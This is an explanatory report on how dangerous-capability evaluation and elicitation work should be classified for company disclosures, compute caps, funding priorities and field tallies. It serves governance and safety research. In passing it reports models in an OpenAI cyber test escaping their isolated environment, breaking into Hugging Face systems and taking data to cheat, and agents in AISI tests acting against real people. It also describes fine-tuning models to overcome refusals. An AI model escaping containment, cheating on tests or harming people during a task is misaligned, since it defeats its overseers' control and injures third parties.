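# Classifying dangerous-capability evaluation and elicitation research as safety or capabilities work

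## What dangerous-capability evaluation teams do and why their label is disputed

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, mostly on the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluation team is a group whose main task is this testing.

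People who track AI research often divide it into safety work, which they count as reducing the risks of AI, and capabilities work, which they count as making AI models able to do more. Dangerous-capability evaluation teams fit neither category neatly. They try to find dangerous capabilities before those capabilities cause harm, but this requires getting the best performance they can out of a model, and some of the tools they build to do so would also make the model better at ordinary tasks. Anyone classifying such a team, for a company's report or a funder's portfolio, first needs to know what work its members do.

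### Ability and inclination

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a group from the AI companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and from several universities. It proposed two kinds of test for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do, while alignment evaluations test what it tends to do, such as whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists shutdown.

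Dangerous-capability evaluation teams test what a model can do rather than what it is inclined to do. If a model refuses to help with a break-in, the refusal is evidence about its inclinations but doesn't show whether it could help, so the team looks for a way around the refusal, as a determined criminal would. Shevlane and colleagues accordingly recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own behaviour goes wrong. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes long-horizon planning and AI development alongside cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. A developer with no interest in safety would also want a model that plans well and does good AI research, and this overlap is one reason the teams' label is disputed.

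A test meant to measure ability can also produce evidence about conduct. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an internal cyber test at OpenAI in July 2026. During the test, the models found a way out of their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat.

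### One cyber test from start to finish

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it would help criminals break into business networks. The company, the test and the numbers below are invented, but the steps are the ones practitioners describe.

The evaluation team starts with a threat model, a specific account of who might do what harm and how. Here the threat is a small gang that can buy stolen passwords, and its bottleneck is that nobody in it has the skill to get from one employee's laptop to control of the whole network. CSIS compares the harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's money, expertise and equipment to rungs already on a ladder. The evaluation should measure how many rungs the model adds for that actor beyond what existing tools supply. A model's hacking skill may add a great deal for the gang but nothing for an intelligence agency with its own experts.

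Next the team turns the story into tasks it can run. Beth Barnes, a co-founder of the independent evaluation group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), explained to Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that evaluators work out which activities the threat would involve, then write a task for each one that they can code and repeat. The tasks lose some realism because evaluators can't let a model commit real crimes. Our team builds a copy of a company network on isolated machines and writes 40 tasks. Each task hides a string of text where only an intruder with the right access could read it, and the model succeeds by returning the string. Hackers use such puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges, for training and sport. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind's evaluators have used them too. The team uses ten tasks for development and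 holds back the other 30.

Skilled people try the tasks first, and these trials can reveal unexpected problems. Barnes gave the example of a task that works on a researcher's laptop but becomes impossible in a data centre because a website's bot detector blocks the traffic. She also recalled a research engineer from Anthropic who scored nothing on a trial task after spending the whole session on an ambitious approach that failed.

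For the first run, the team gives the model a paragraph of instructions and a command line. The model solves one of the ten development tasks, and someone reads the logs of the nine failures. In four, the model declined to take part. In three, it ran a scanning program whose long output pushed the earlier steps out of its context window. In one, the machine lacked a tool the model needed. The last was the only one in which the model had everything it needed and still failed to find the way in.

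Barnes calls failures of the first sort spurious, and an evaluation team has to fix them before it measures anything. Fixing them is a large part of elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give on a task through prompting, tools, scaffolds or further training. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and retry, so that it can act as an agent. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds other techniques, such as generating several answers and picking the best, or having several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

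The team installs the missing tool and writes a scaffold that trims long outputs, keeps notes on what the model has found and has it try another approach after a dead end. The refusals need a stronger method, so the team trains a copy of the model on examples in which it complies. Companies provide for this in their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such rules, quotes one framework as an example. Under that framework, if preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazard, evaluators go on to prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and agentic tools, partly to "overcome model refusals".

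After three weeks the model solves six of the ten development tasks. The team cannot report that score, because it tuned the scaffold on those tasks. It freezes the set-up and tests the model on the 30 tasks it had held back, and the model solves 17. With the original bare set-up, the model solves only 3 of the same 30. The 14-task difference is an elicitation gap, the difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with better elicitation.

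The company had decided beforehand that 15 solved tasks would mean the model might supply the gang's missing skill. The model solved 17, which bears on a scaling decision, the developer's choice to train, deploy or hold back a more capable model. The company might delay release, or go ahead with stronger safeguards. Phuong said that Google DeepMind sets its tests to trigger some time before a capability becomes critical, so that safeguards are ready in time. She also called the link between tests and threat models at that time "very rough", and choosing 15 rather than 12 or 20 is a judgement about that link.

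The team then writes its report. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats evaluations as scientific experiments and asks what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. CSIS describes a biology study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. Writing a good protocol is different from completing the experiment. Likewise, our team can claim only that the model broke into a copied network with no defenders watching. The report should name the actor, the tools, the time allowed and the elicitation methods, because 17 out of 30 means little without them.

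### A failed test and a safe model

If the team had stopped after the first run, it would have reported a score of one task out of ten, and the company could have released the model as harmless. The model would have been just as dangerous as before, because the gang would have needed only a better scaffold, and perhaps a way round the refusals, to use the skill the test had missed.

Success is stronger evidence than failure in these evaluations. A model that breaks into the test network has shown that it can, barring a leaked solution or cheating of the kind OpenAI saw. When a model fails, it may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have brought it out, and they cannot tell which from the score alone. Researchers often face this problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, cites the evaluation group Apollo Research for the observation that models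 that fail without tools or scaffolds often succeed with them. It also cites METR for evidence that elicitation made more difference than the model version on certain agentic tasks.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on the threat. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and available computing power, so effort that matches what a gang could do may fall far short of what a state could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also asks whether a company's elicitation would match that of likely attackers. It gave the framework quoted above half marks on this point because the company listed sensible methods but offered no evidence that they would be enough.

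Nobody can show that elicitation is complete. Barnes told Filan that evaluators lacked good evidence for upper bounds on what a model can do, and that she could not exclude some untried trick that would make even GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, much more able. She would be reassured by a model that failed, even after fine-tuning, to learn some judgement the dangerous task clearly requires, such as recognising when a strategy is not working. She took some comfort from a forecast her group made before GPT-4's release of how quickly the public would elicit abilities that its own tests had missed, because the surprises came in at the low end. But GPT-4 is one early model, and the gap between what tests find and what users later elicit could differ for later models. A team that wants its negative results to be credible has little choice but to become very good at elicitation.

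### Who runs the tests

Companies test their own models. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for this, since insiders know the model's design and have deeper access than customers. But they suggested that internal evaluators might work independently of the model builders and report directly to the company's leaders. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team publishes research on emerging risks. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* also list the outside bodies that have tested its models, including AISI, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

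Evaluators can learn more from a test that is closer to real conditions, but such a test can also do more damage. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the government institute AISI, describes a cyber evaluation in which AISI gave agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened its internet controls, set up live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and it was able to resume most evaluation activity.

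METR is the best-known independent group. It recently investigated the behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in and published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed one of its own risk thresholds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. This kind of independent work still depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR tried to mark where this non-public evidence had shaped its conclusions.

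### The dispute over the label

Evaluation teams aim to reduce risk by helping developers and governments learn what a model can do before criminals do. Those who call this safety work point to that aim and to the subject of the tests. Those who doubt the label point to the work's other effects. A scaffold that helps a model recover from dead ends in a test network would also help it recover from dead ends in office work, and a low score can clear the way for a bigger model as easily as a high score can block it. Evaluators are aware of these effects. Shevlane and colleagues discussed ways in which evaluation work could cause unintended harm, and AISI wants to share elicitation practices with "broader capabilities communities" as well as safety researchers, to bring out both beneficial and dangerous abilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing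 AI development, would count computing power as capabilities spending if its use has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also serves safety. Under that rule, computing power used by a team that builds strong scaffolds could count as capabilities spending, whatever the team's intentions.

How a company classifies its evaluation team matters more when its safety share is small. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported. Suppose a company with a similar share uses 1,000 units of computing power a week for research, of which 60 count as safety work, and its evaluation team uses 20 of those 60. If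 the company stops counting the team as safety, its safety share drops from 6 per cent to 4, a fall of one third, while the remainder rises from 940 units to 960, or about 2 per cent, even though the work is unchanged. An outsider comparing this company with an identical one that still counted the team as safety would conclude that it cared much less about the risks.

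## Deciding what the figure is for

Before the company in that example settles on 6 per cent or 4, it needs to know what its readers will do with the number. A journalist may want to know whether the company takes the risks seriously. A regulator may want to cap capabilities work, a science ministry may be choosing research to fund, and a scholar may only want to describe the field. All of them might ask for the safety share, but misclassifying the evaluation team would cause a different problem for each.

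Sorting the team's activities by subject, purpose and effect helps describe the work. It doesn't show which labelling mistake would do more harm, and the choice of label often has to depend on that.

### Showing effort

Anthropic published its estimate on 17 September 2026, along with measurements of how much of its AI research AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents. It said the public needs more information while the world considers slowing frontier AI development. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company tracks computing power because the way developers allocate it shows where they put their effort and how that changes over time.

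The 6 per cent, for the week of 13 to 20 July, leaves out the computing power that runs Claude for customers. EconoTimes reported the number without defining safety work or mentioning evaluations, and the definition makes a difference. Suppose two companies both report 6 per cent, and each has an evaluation team that uses 1 per cent of its research computing power. One company includes the team in its 6 per cent and the other leaves it out. If both included it, they would report 6 and 7 per cent. On that count, the second company does a sixth more safety work than the first, but readers couldn't tell this from the headlines.

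The short period adds to the uncertainty. An evaluation team probably uses far more chip time when it has a new model to test than in the weeks after a release, so a single week could fall in a peak or a lull. Dean and Larsen imagine companies reporting every two weeks, and a series of those reports would smooth out the peaks.

When a company publishes its safety share to show effort, counting too much as safety work is a worse error than counting too little. If the company leaves out evaluation work that does reduce risk, outsiders will think worse of it than they should, but the company is the one harmed, knows the facts, and can correct the impression with a sentence of explanation. Outsiders have no way to find out that the figure includes work that mostly makes models better, so they will think better of the company than they should. The company also writes the definition, and a wide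 one makes it look better.

The evaluation team should still count as safety work by default, with its share printed separately. If it didn't count, a company under pressure to raise its safety share would have a reason to move chips from dangerous-capability tests to whatever did. The company in the earlier example would report 6 per cent, including 2 percentage points for evaluation, which readers who reject the label could subtract.

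Figures published for one purpose also get used for another, and a share reported as a sign of effort could become a quota. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Wheatley quotes the company as saying that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and could therefore be used to slow development. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the leading developers to coordinate on a slowdown.

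A quota would make a loose definition much more harmful. Suppose every developer had to reserve 10 per cent of its research computing power for safety. The example company uses 60 of its 1,000 units for safety work and another 40 for a group that builds scaffolds for its office software. If it renamed that group's work "elicitation research", it would reach 100 units and meet the quota without running any more dangerous-capability tests.

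Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like these. They could catch the renaming if they looked at the work as well as its title. But evaluators from a group such as METR would be classifying work much like their own.

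### Limiting capabilities work

Researchers call the deliberate slowing of AI development "pacing". As a first step, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that a company divides the computing power they can see as it claims, and that it isn't hiding more elsewhere. Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on unmonitored chips.

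Dean and Larsen turn this into a procedure. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the person responsible, the model and the data. For runs of finished models, the log also records whether the output feeds into later training. The company converts hours on different chips to a common unit, and then people and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. The company publishes the totals, and an outside auditor verifies them.

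Their example disclosure, for an imaginary company, puts 64 per cent of all computing power in capabilities research and 4 per cent in non-capabilities research. Serving customers takes 19 per cent, classifiers that detect misuse take 4 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle. The 4 per cent for non-capabilities research isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 per cent, which is a share of research alone. As a share of research, the imaginary company's figure is 4 parts in 68, or 5.9 per cent. The categories may not match exactly either, since research can have little effect on capabilities without being about safety.

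Dean and Larsen put evaluations under "internal inference", which means running already trained models for the company's own use. This category also includes internal coding agents and the trial runs that models make during reinforcement learning (training by reward). Dean and Larsen divide internal inference into a capabilities part and a safety part. The safety part consists of runs without significant capabilities externalities, which are gains in what AI systems can do that result from work done for another purpose. Other writers call these capability spillovers. An evaluation can therefore fall in either part, depending on its spillover.

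The invented cyber test from the previous section shows how the division might work. Running the frozen set-up on the 30 held-back tasks produced little besides a score for a release decision, which fits the safety part. The three weeks of repeated runs on the ten development tasks are harder to place, because they improved a scaffold that would also help with office work. A strict auditor could count them as capabilities work, since Dean and Larsen include experiments to improve algorithms and data in that category, along with the internal runs that support them. The team also trained a copy of the model to stop refusing, which is training rather than inference. Its label depends on whether the copy became more capable or only refused less.

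How such cases are classified depends heavily on the rule's wording. Read literally, Dean and Larsen's test of "any positive capabilities effects" counts almost everything the evaluation team does as capabilities work, since even a bare score helps the developer see where its model is weak. Yet their category of safety runs excludes only *significant* externalities, and their non-capabilities research may have minimal ones. Under that looser wording, the held-back test counts as safety. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact line matters little as long as no company can use its non-capabilities computing power in a way that has large spillovers. That suggests reading "any" somewhat loosely and asking how much a developer could gain from each evaluation project.

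A second proposal appeared on the same day, 17 November 2026. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say that restricting the activities a definition covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies reshape or rename their work to escape it, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They point out that a definition covering all work by AI companies would meet these requirements. They want a narrower one so that companies can use the remaining computing power for safety, and so that outsiders keep their access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Evaluation teams also produce this information, which is an argument for leaving their work out of the definition.

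But Westover and Sheffield would decide doubtful cases the other way. They write that "false-positives are better than false-negatives", meaning that counting harmless work as capabilities is much more acceptable than letting work that speeds up AI progress pass as something else. They also say their definition can't measure whether a given activity will end up improving capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy. They would consider dropping the exemption for "narrow safety activities" if it made the definition too hard to apply. A labeller who followed this approach would need good evidence that an elicitation project's spillover was small before exempting it.

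Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI, by about a year. An invented example with that cap shows why the two errors differ so much in size. A company has 10,000 units of computing power and may use 1,500 for capabilities research. Its evaluation team uses 50. If the auditor wrongly counts the team as capabilities work and the company keeps it running, other capabilities research loses 50 units, about 3 per cent of the allowance. Suppose instead that the rule exempts elicitation, and the company moves 500 units of scaffold development into the evaluation team. The company then uses 2,000 units for capabilities, a third more than the cap allows, but reports 1,500.

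Dean and Larsen list the misclassification of capabilities work among the attacks that worry them most, and note that it can occur without explicit deception. People whose budget depends on how their work is classified will tend to find reasons for the favourable label. As part of the remedy, Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the draws are independent, a project that uses 5 per cent of the company's non-capabilities computing power has a 79 per cent chance of appearing in any one report. A project that uses 1 per cent has a 26 per cent chance, but would almost certainly appear at least once in a year of reports every two weeks. An evaluation team that relied on the exemption should therefore expect to explain its work in public.

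Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the figure where misreporting carries penalties. This would give a company's labels legal weight that they lack in a blog post. Dean and Larsen would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later move to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

Both proposals measure chip time, which is a weak guide to what an evaluation team contributes. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. That is reasonable for a limit on chips, and it avoids many small disputes, because writing better prompts or installing a missing tool takes hardly any computing power. But the invented team's scaffold took mainly staff time, and together with the refusal training it raised the score on the held-back tasks from 3 to 17. A scaffold that needed little computing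 power but spread through the company could improve its products more than a large batch of test runs would, however the auditors classified the chip time.

Lifland gives another reason to watch this kind of work. If a pacing rule delays only large training runs, software progress continues, and the developer can use all of it at once when the next run goes ahead. Others could also steal it, or it could spread by itself. Lifland is discussing AI research in general, and elicitation is a small part of that. Still, new ways of getting more out of a model are software progress, and an exempt team could keep producing them throughout a slowdown.

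Labelling evaluation work as capabilities research could leave evaluators short of computing power, a drawback that the proposals' leaning towards caution could hide. In Dean and Larsen's example of a paced company, capabilities research falls from 64 per cent of computing power to 19, and non-capabilities research rises from 4 per cent to 11. The label therefore determines whether the evaluation team competes for a share of a budget that has shrunk by 70 per cent or one that has almost tripled. A manager forced to choose between the company's next model and a third round of cyber tests might well cut the tests. Lifland considers measurements of capability necessary for some pacing proposals and highly desirable for all of them, and some of these proposals would slow a company only when risk assessments or capability thresholds call for it. A cap that led to fewer evaluations would make those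 thresholds harder to enforce.

An allowance with a fixed ceiling for dangerous-capability tests would avoid much of this. The auditor could count the team's projects as capabilities work by default, exempt those whose spillover is clearly small, and let the rest draw on the allowance. The company couldn't hide 500 units of scaffold development under a ceiling of 60, and no manager would have to choose between the tests and the next model.

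### Setting research priorities

Funders and governments use lists of research priorities to decide where new money should go. Such a list classifies questions and methods, so a funder can support part of an evaluation team's work without labelling the whole team.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of researchers from universities, companies and governments, separates assessing dangerous capabilities from eliciting more of them. The distinction suits a funder, who wants to learn how dangerous models are without paying for more dangerous ones. Evaluation teams will find it harder to apply, because they can't assess a model properly without elicitation.

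Evaluators use the word "elicitation" both for letting a model use skills it already has and for teaching it new ones. The invented team did the first when it installed a missing tool and trimmed the long outputs. It might have done the second if it had trained the model on thousands of worked examples of network break-ins. One workable test for a funder is whether the method goes beyond what the people in the threat model could do themselves. If a criminal gang could build the same scaffold in a month, the team has learned something about the gang's prospects. If the method needs computing power or expertise that only a leading developer has, the team may have created a danger that the threat model didn't contain. It would then need another reason for the work, such as a threat model about a state.

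*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) contains an earlier list. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and sets out what that research should include. The list includes evaluation for dangerous capabilities, with rigorous methods both to elicit capabilities and to assess them, so a company that followed it could count its evaluation team towards the third. The difference from the Singapore document may be smaller than it looks, since the 2024 paper treats elicitation as part of measurement, while the later distinction concerns eliciting further dangerous capabilities.

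The label of one team matters little against a target of a third. The example company reports 6 per cent with its evaluation team and 4 per cent without it, both far below 33. These figures also can't be compared directly with the target, because Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote about budgets and Anthropic measured computing power. Some safety research needs many people and few chips, so a company's safety share could be larger in money than in computing power. For a target stated in money, a labeller should start with the team's salaries and then add the cost of its computing power.

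In a list of funding priorities, leaving out assessment is a worse error than including capabilities work. Developers already have commercial reasons to improve their models' performance, so ordinary scaffolding will go ahead whether or not a safety funder supports it. They have weaker reasons to find out, and to publish, how much a model would help a criminal, so that question may go unanswered if the list omits it. The second error still matters where the capability is dangerous and has little commercial value, such as troubleshooting work with a pathogen, because a grant could fund a hazard that the market would not have produced. A funder can guard against this by supporting the assessment and attaching conditions to any project that trains new dangerous skills into a model.

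### Tallying the field

Some labellers only want to know how much safety research exists, who does it and how its mix is changing, and have no cap to set or funding to allocate. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into categories. They counted evaluations, which made up 11 per cent of the papers, as safety research, but noted that such work can also inform capability gains.

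Eleven per cent of the 80 papers is about nine. If a reader rejects the classification and removes them, 71 remain and every other category's share rises slightly. A category with 20 papers would go from 25 per cent of the total to 28. The dispute therefore changes the shares fairly little, and because evaluations have their own category, anyone can redo the calculation.

Comparisons between companies are more sensitive to how evaluation papers are classified when the numbers are small. Suppose one company published 20 safety papers, six of them on evaluation, and another published 18, one of them on evaluation. The first company leads 20 to 18 if evaluation counts as safety work but trails 14 to 17 if it doesn't. A writer who ranks the companies should give both orders or say that the ranking depends on how evaluation is classified.

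The sorting method matters as much as the rule. Someone with several hundred publications to classify may give the titles to a language model and ask for a category. This is quick and repeatable, but a title usually reveals a paper's subject and seldom its purpose or effects. "Autonomous agents for network intrusion" might measure a threat, introduce a better agent, or both. The model would have to guess, and its guesses could be biased in the same direction for a whole group of similar papers. Reading the abstracts would catch many of these cases, and two people could label a sample by hand to show how often the model's labels differ from theirs.

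A company's publications are also an unrepresentative sample of its work. A developer has commercial reasons to keep its best training methods secret and fewer reasons to hide a safety result that reflects well on it, so safety work probably makes up a larger share of its papers than of its research. Evaluation teams publish selectively too, because a full account of how they elicited a dangerous capability could help others do the same. Counting each publication as one unit also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long laboratory trial.

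Neither label is clearly better for a tally. Inconsistent labelling distorts the count, for instance when a labeller calls a METR cyber evaluation safety work and a similar developer paper capabilities work, or when the rule changes between two years and the change looks like a trend. Leaving evaluations out would also omit much of the output of independent evaluation groups. The most useful default is to keep evaluation as a separate category within safety, state the rule, and list borderline papers so that others can reclassify them.

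| Use of the figure | Costlier error | Default label for an evaluation team |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a company's effort | Counting capabilities work as safety work, since outsiders can't correct it | Safety work, on a separate line |
| Limiting capabilities work | Letting capabilities work pass as something else, since companies can then move more of it through the gap | Capabilities work, except projects with clearly small spillover; a fixed allowance protects necessary tests |
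| Setting research priorities | Leaving out the assessment of dangerous capabilities, since few others will pay for it | Safety work for assessment; conditions on work that adds dangerous skills |
| Tallying the field | Applying different rules to similar work, since the difference looks like a finding | Safety work, as its own category |

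## Listing the team's activities and testing each by subject, purpose and effect

Two of those defaults, for limiting capabilities work and for setting research priorities, split the team's work, so one label for the whole team won't work for either. The labeller needs to sort activities, meaning pieces of work with their own product, such as a set of tasks, a scaffold or a recommendation.

Suppose the invented company's evaluation team has 12 members. Two build scaffolds and one fine-tunes models, and the repeated runs of these three use 15 of the team's 20 units of computing power. Labeling the whole team capabilities work would be wrong for the other nine people, but labeling it safety work may be wrong for most of the computing power.

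A single computing job would be too small a unit to classify. Dean and Larsen sort logged jobs by whether each contributed to capabilities research, which suits a limit on chips. But an evaluator who spends a month interviewing virologists about the hardest step in a protocol logs almost no computing jobs.

A drawback of sorting by activity is that the activities depend on one another. If a manager cut the invented team's elicitation because of its label, the team would be back to the misleading score of 3. A capabilities label describes the scaffold work but is not a reason to stop that work.

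### Seven activities

1. Threat modelling. METR (2024) lists several things evaluators are unsure of here, including how autonomous agents might cause harm, how the world would respond to an attack and which capabilities an attack requires. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from an association of AI companies, the threat should be a specific actor and not an adversary with unlimited resources. One example is a thief who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but little computing power or data for fine-tuning.

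2. Task building. METR prefers an evenly spaced scale of difficulty to a single pass mark, because a scale shows how much margin remains and helps evaluators forecast when a developer will need stronger precautions. Tasks with automatic scoring are also good material for reinforcement learning, so a developer could train on them.

3. Routine test runs. The team runs a frozen set-up on each new model and records the score. This produces little new software, but it can use a lot of chip time. UK AISI found that recent models can make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual allowance of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) in cyber tests. A team that keeps its old limits may therefore miss much of what a model can do. If it raises them, it is doing elicitation by spending more instead of by writing a better scaffold.

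4. Scaffold and prompt development. The invented team spent most of its three weeks on this.

5. Fine-tuning a model to its peak on a dangerous task. The team trains a copy on worked examples until its score stops rising, which may teach it things the original didn't know.

6. Trials of how much a model helps people. Volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model alone, and people with the model. They divide the score of people with the model by the score of people without it, so a ratio of 5 means that the model multiplied performance fivefold. If people alone score zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign that the model has made a harmless person dangerous. They consider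 a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect.

7. Advice on thresholds. The team recommends which results should trigger which precautions. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, described this as part of the work of METR's policy team, which he directs.

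### Defining the three tests

Under the subject test, an activity is safety work if its main subject is a risk from AI or a way of detecting or reducing one. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research publications, similarly counts an article only if its main subject is AI safety. A short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. The result depends on how the rule defines the subject. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects". That fits misuse awkwardly, because a model that helps a criminal break into a network may be working normally. ETO also treats public policy research as less likely to qualify, which could exclude advice on thresholds. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing existential risks, instead lists monitoring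 as one of four areas of safety research. Monitoring includes identifying malicious use and hidden abilities, so dangerous-capability evaluation fits easily.

Under the purpose test, an activity is safety work if the people who commission it intend its results to reduce risk, and would drop or change the work if it stopped serving that purpose. The commissioners' purpose counts because a researcher may worry about cyberattacks while the manager paying for the project wants a better agent. Evaluators usually say their purpose is to inform a decision. The funder Open Philanthropy notes that "if-then commitments", in which developers promise to take steps such as pausing training if a model reaches a certain capability, rely on accurate evaluations.

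The effect test compares what happens if the team does the work with what happens if it doesn't. The activity is safety work if it removes more risk, for instance by delaying a dangerous release, than its capability spillover adds. Spillover that someone else was about to cause doesn't count as added risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain why S belongs in the calculation. A more intelligent model may avoid more mistakes, but it is also better at causing harm if someone directs it to, so a gain in general ability has a mixed effect on safety. They imagine a researcher trying to improve on model A. Model B improves only on a safety measure, while model C improves on both the safety measure and general capabilities. C's overall effect is less clear than B's, even though C may look like a safety success. In another of their examples, training a model to be more accurate makes it more truthful but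 also more capable, so they advise researchers to work on honesty and calibration (making a model's confidence match how often it is right).

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to measure both how far a method advances its safety goal and how far it raises scores that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They want research to improve the balance between safety and capabilities or, more cautiously, to avoid general capability gains as far as possible, because safety research should improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to make the advances and then use them.

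Evaluation teams can't follow this advice directly because their work doesn't make a model safer, so they have no safety score to compare with the capability score. The nearest substitute is how much more accurately the company understands the danger, and whether it makes different decisions as a result. Hendrycks and Mazeika allow for such indirect benefits, since they think it simplistic to require that all work reduce risk directly.

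Elicitation also deliberately raises performance, so the second measurement has to show how much of the gain carries over to ordinary tasks. Suppose the scaffold raises the invented model's score from 3 to 17 of 30 break-in tasks. If its score on 100 office tasks rises only from 50 to 52, nearly all of the gain is specific to hacking. If the office score rises to 70, the team has built a better general agent.

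General benchmark scores can miss dangerous skills. A model that an evaluator has fine-tuned to troubleshoot work with pathogens might score the same as before on every general benchmark and still be far more dangerous if misused. For dangerous-capability evaluation, S therefore has to include dangerous skills as well as general ones.

### Applying the tests

The table gives the label each test suggests for an activity done in good faith. "Open" means the answer depends on something the labeller would have to find out.

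| Activity | Subject test | Purpose test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Safety | Safety, if it determines what the team tests | Probably safety; little for a developer to reuse, though a detailed plan could help a criminal |
| Task building | Safety, if the tasks copy steps in a threat | Safety, if the developer doesn't mean to train on them | Open: do the tasks become training material? |
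| Routine test runs | Safety | Safety, if a decision awaits the score | Probably safety, if the set-up is strong enough to trust a low score |
| Scaffold and prompt development | Unclear; the code is about agents in general | Safety, if the aim is to match a named attacker | Open: how much does it improve ordinary tasks, and who gets the code? |
| Fine-tuning to a peak | Safety, though the product is a more dangerous model | Safety, if the copy serves only the test | Open: what did the copy learn, and who can use it? |
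| Trials with people | Safety | Safety | Probably safety; the trial measures help without changing the model |
| Advice on thresholds | Safety, unless the rule excludes policy | Safety | Open: does the company follow the advice, and is the threshold low enough? |

Threat modelling and trials with people have almost no spillover, so even a small benefit passes the effect test, and they are fairly safe to label without measurement. Advice on thresholds also has almost no spillover, but the benefit, B, could be negative. If evaluators recommend a threshold of 25 solved tasks when a model that solves 15 would give the gang what it needs, a company that follows the advice will release a dangerous model with more confidence than it would have had without it.

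Scaffold development and fine-tuning most need measurement, and they are also likely to use much of the chip time. The purpose test and the effect test can easily give different answers for these two activities.

### A benchmarking group with a new name

A company might have a group that tests its models on mathematics, coding and general reasoning before each product launch. If the company renames the group "safety evaluation" and changes nothing else, anyone who applies the subject test to titles will now count its work as safety work. The main weakness of the subject test is that a company can game it easily by choosing a different word.

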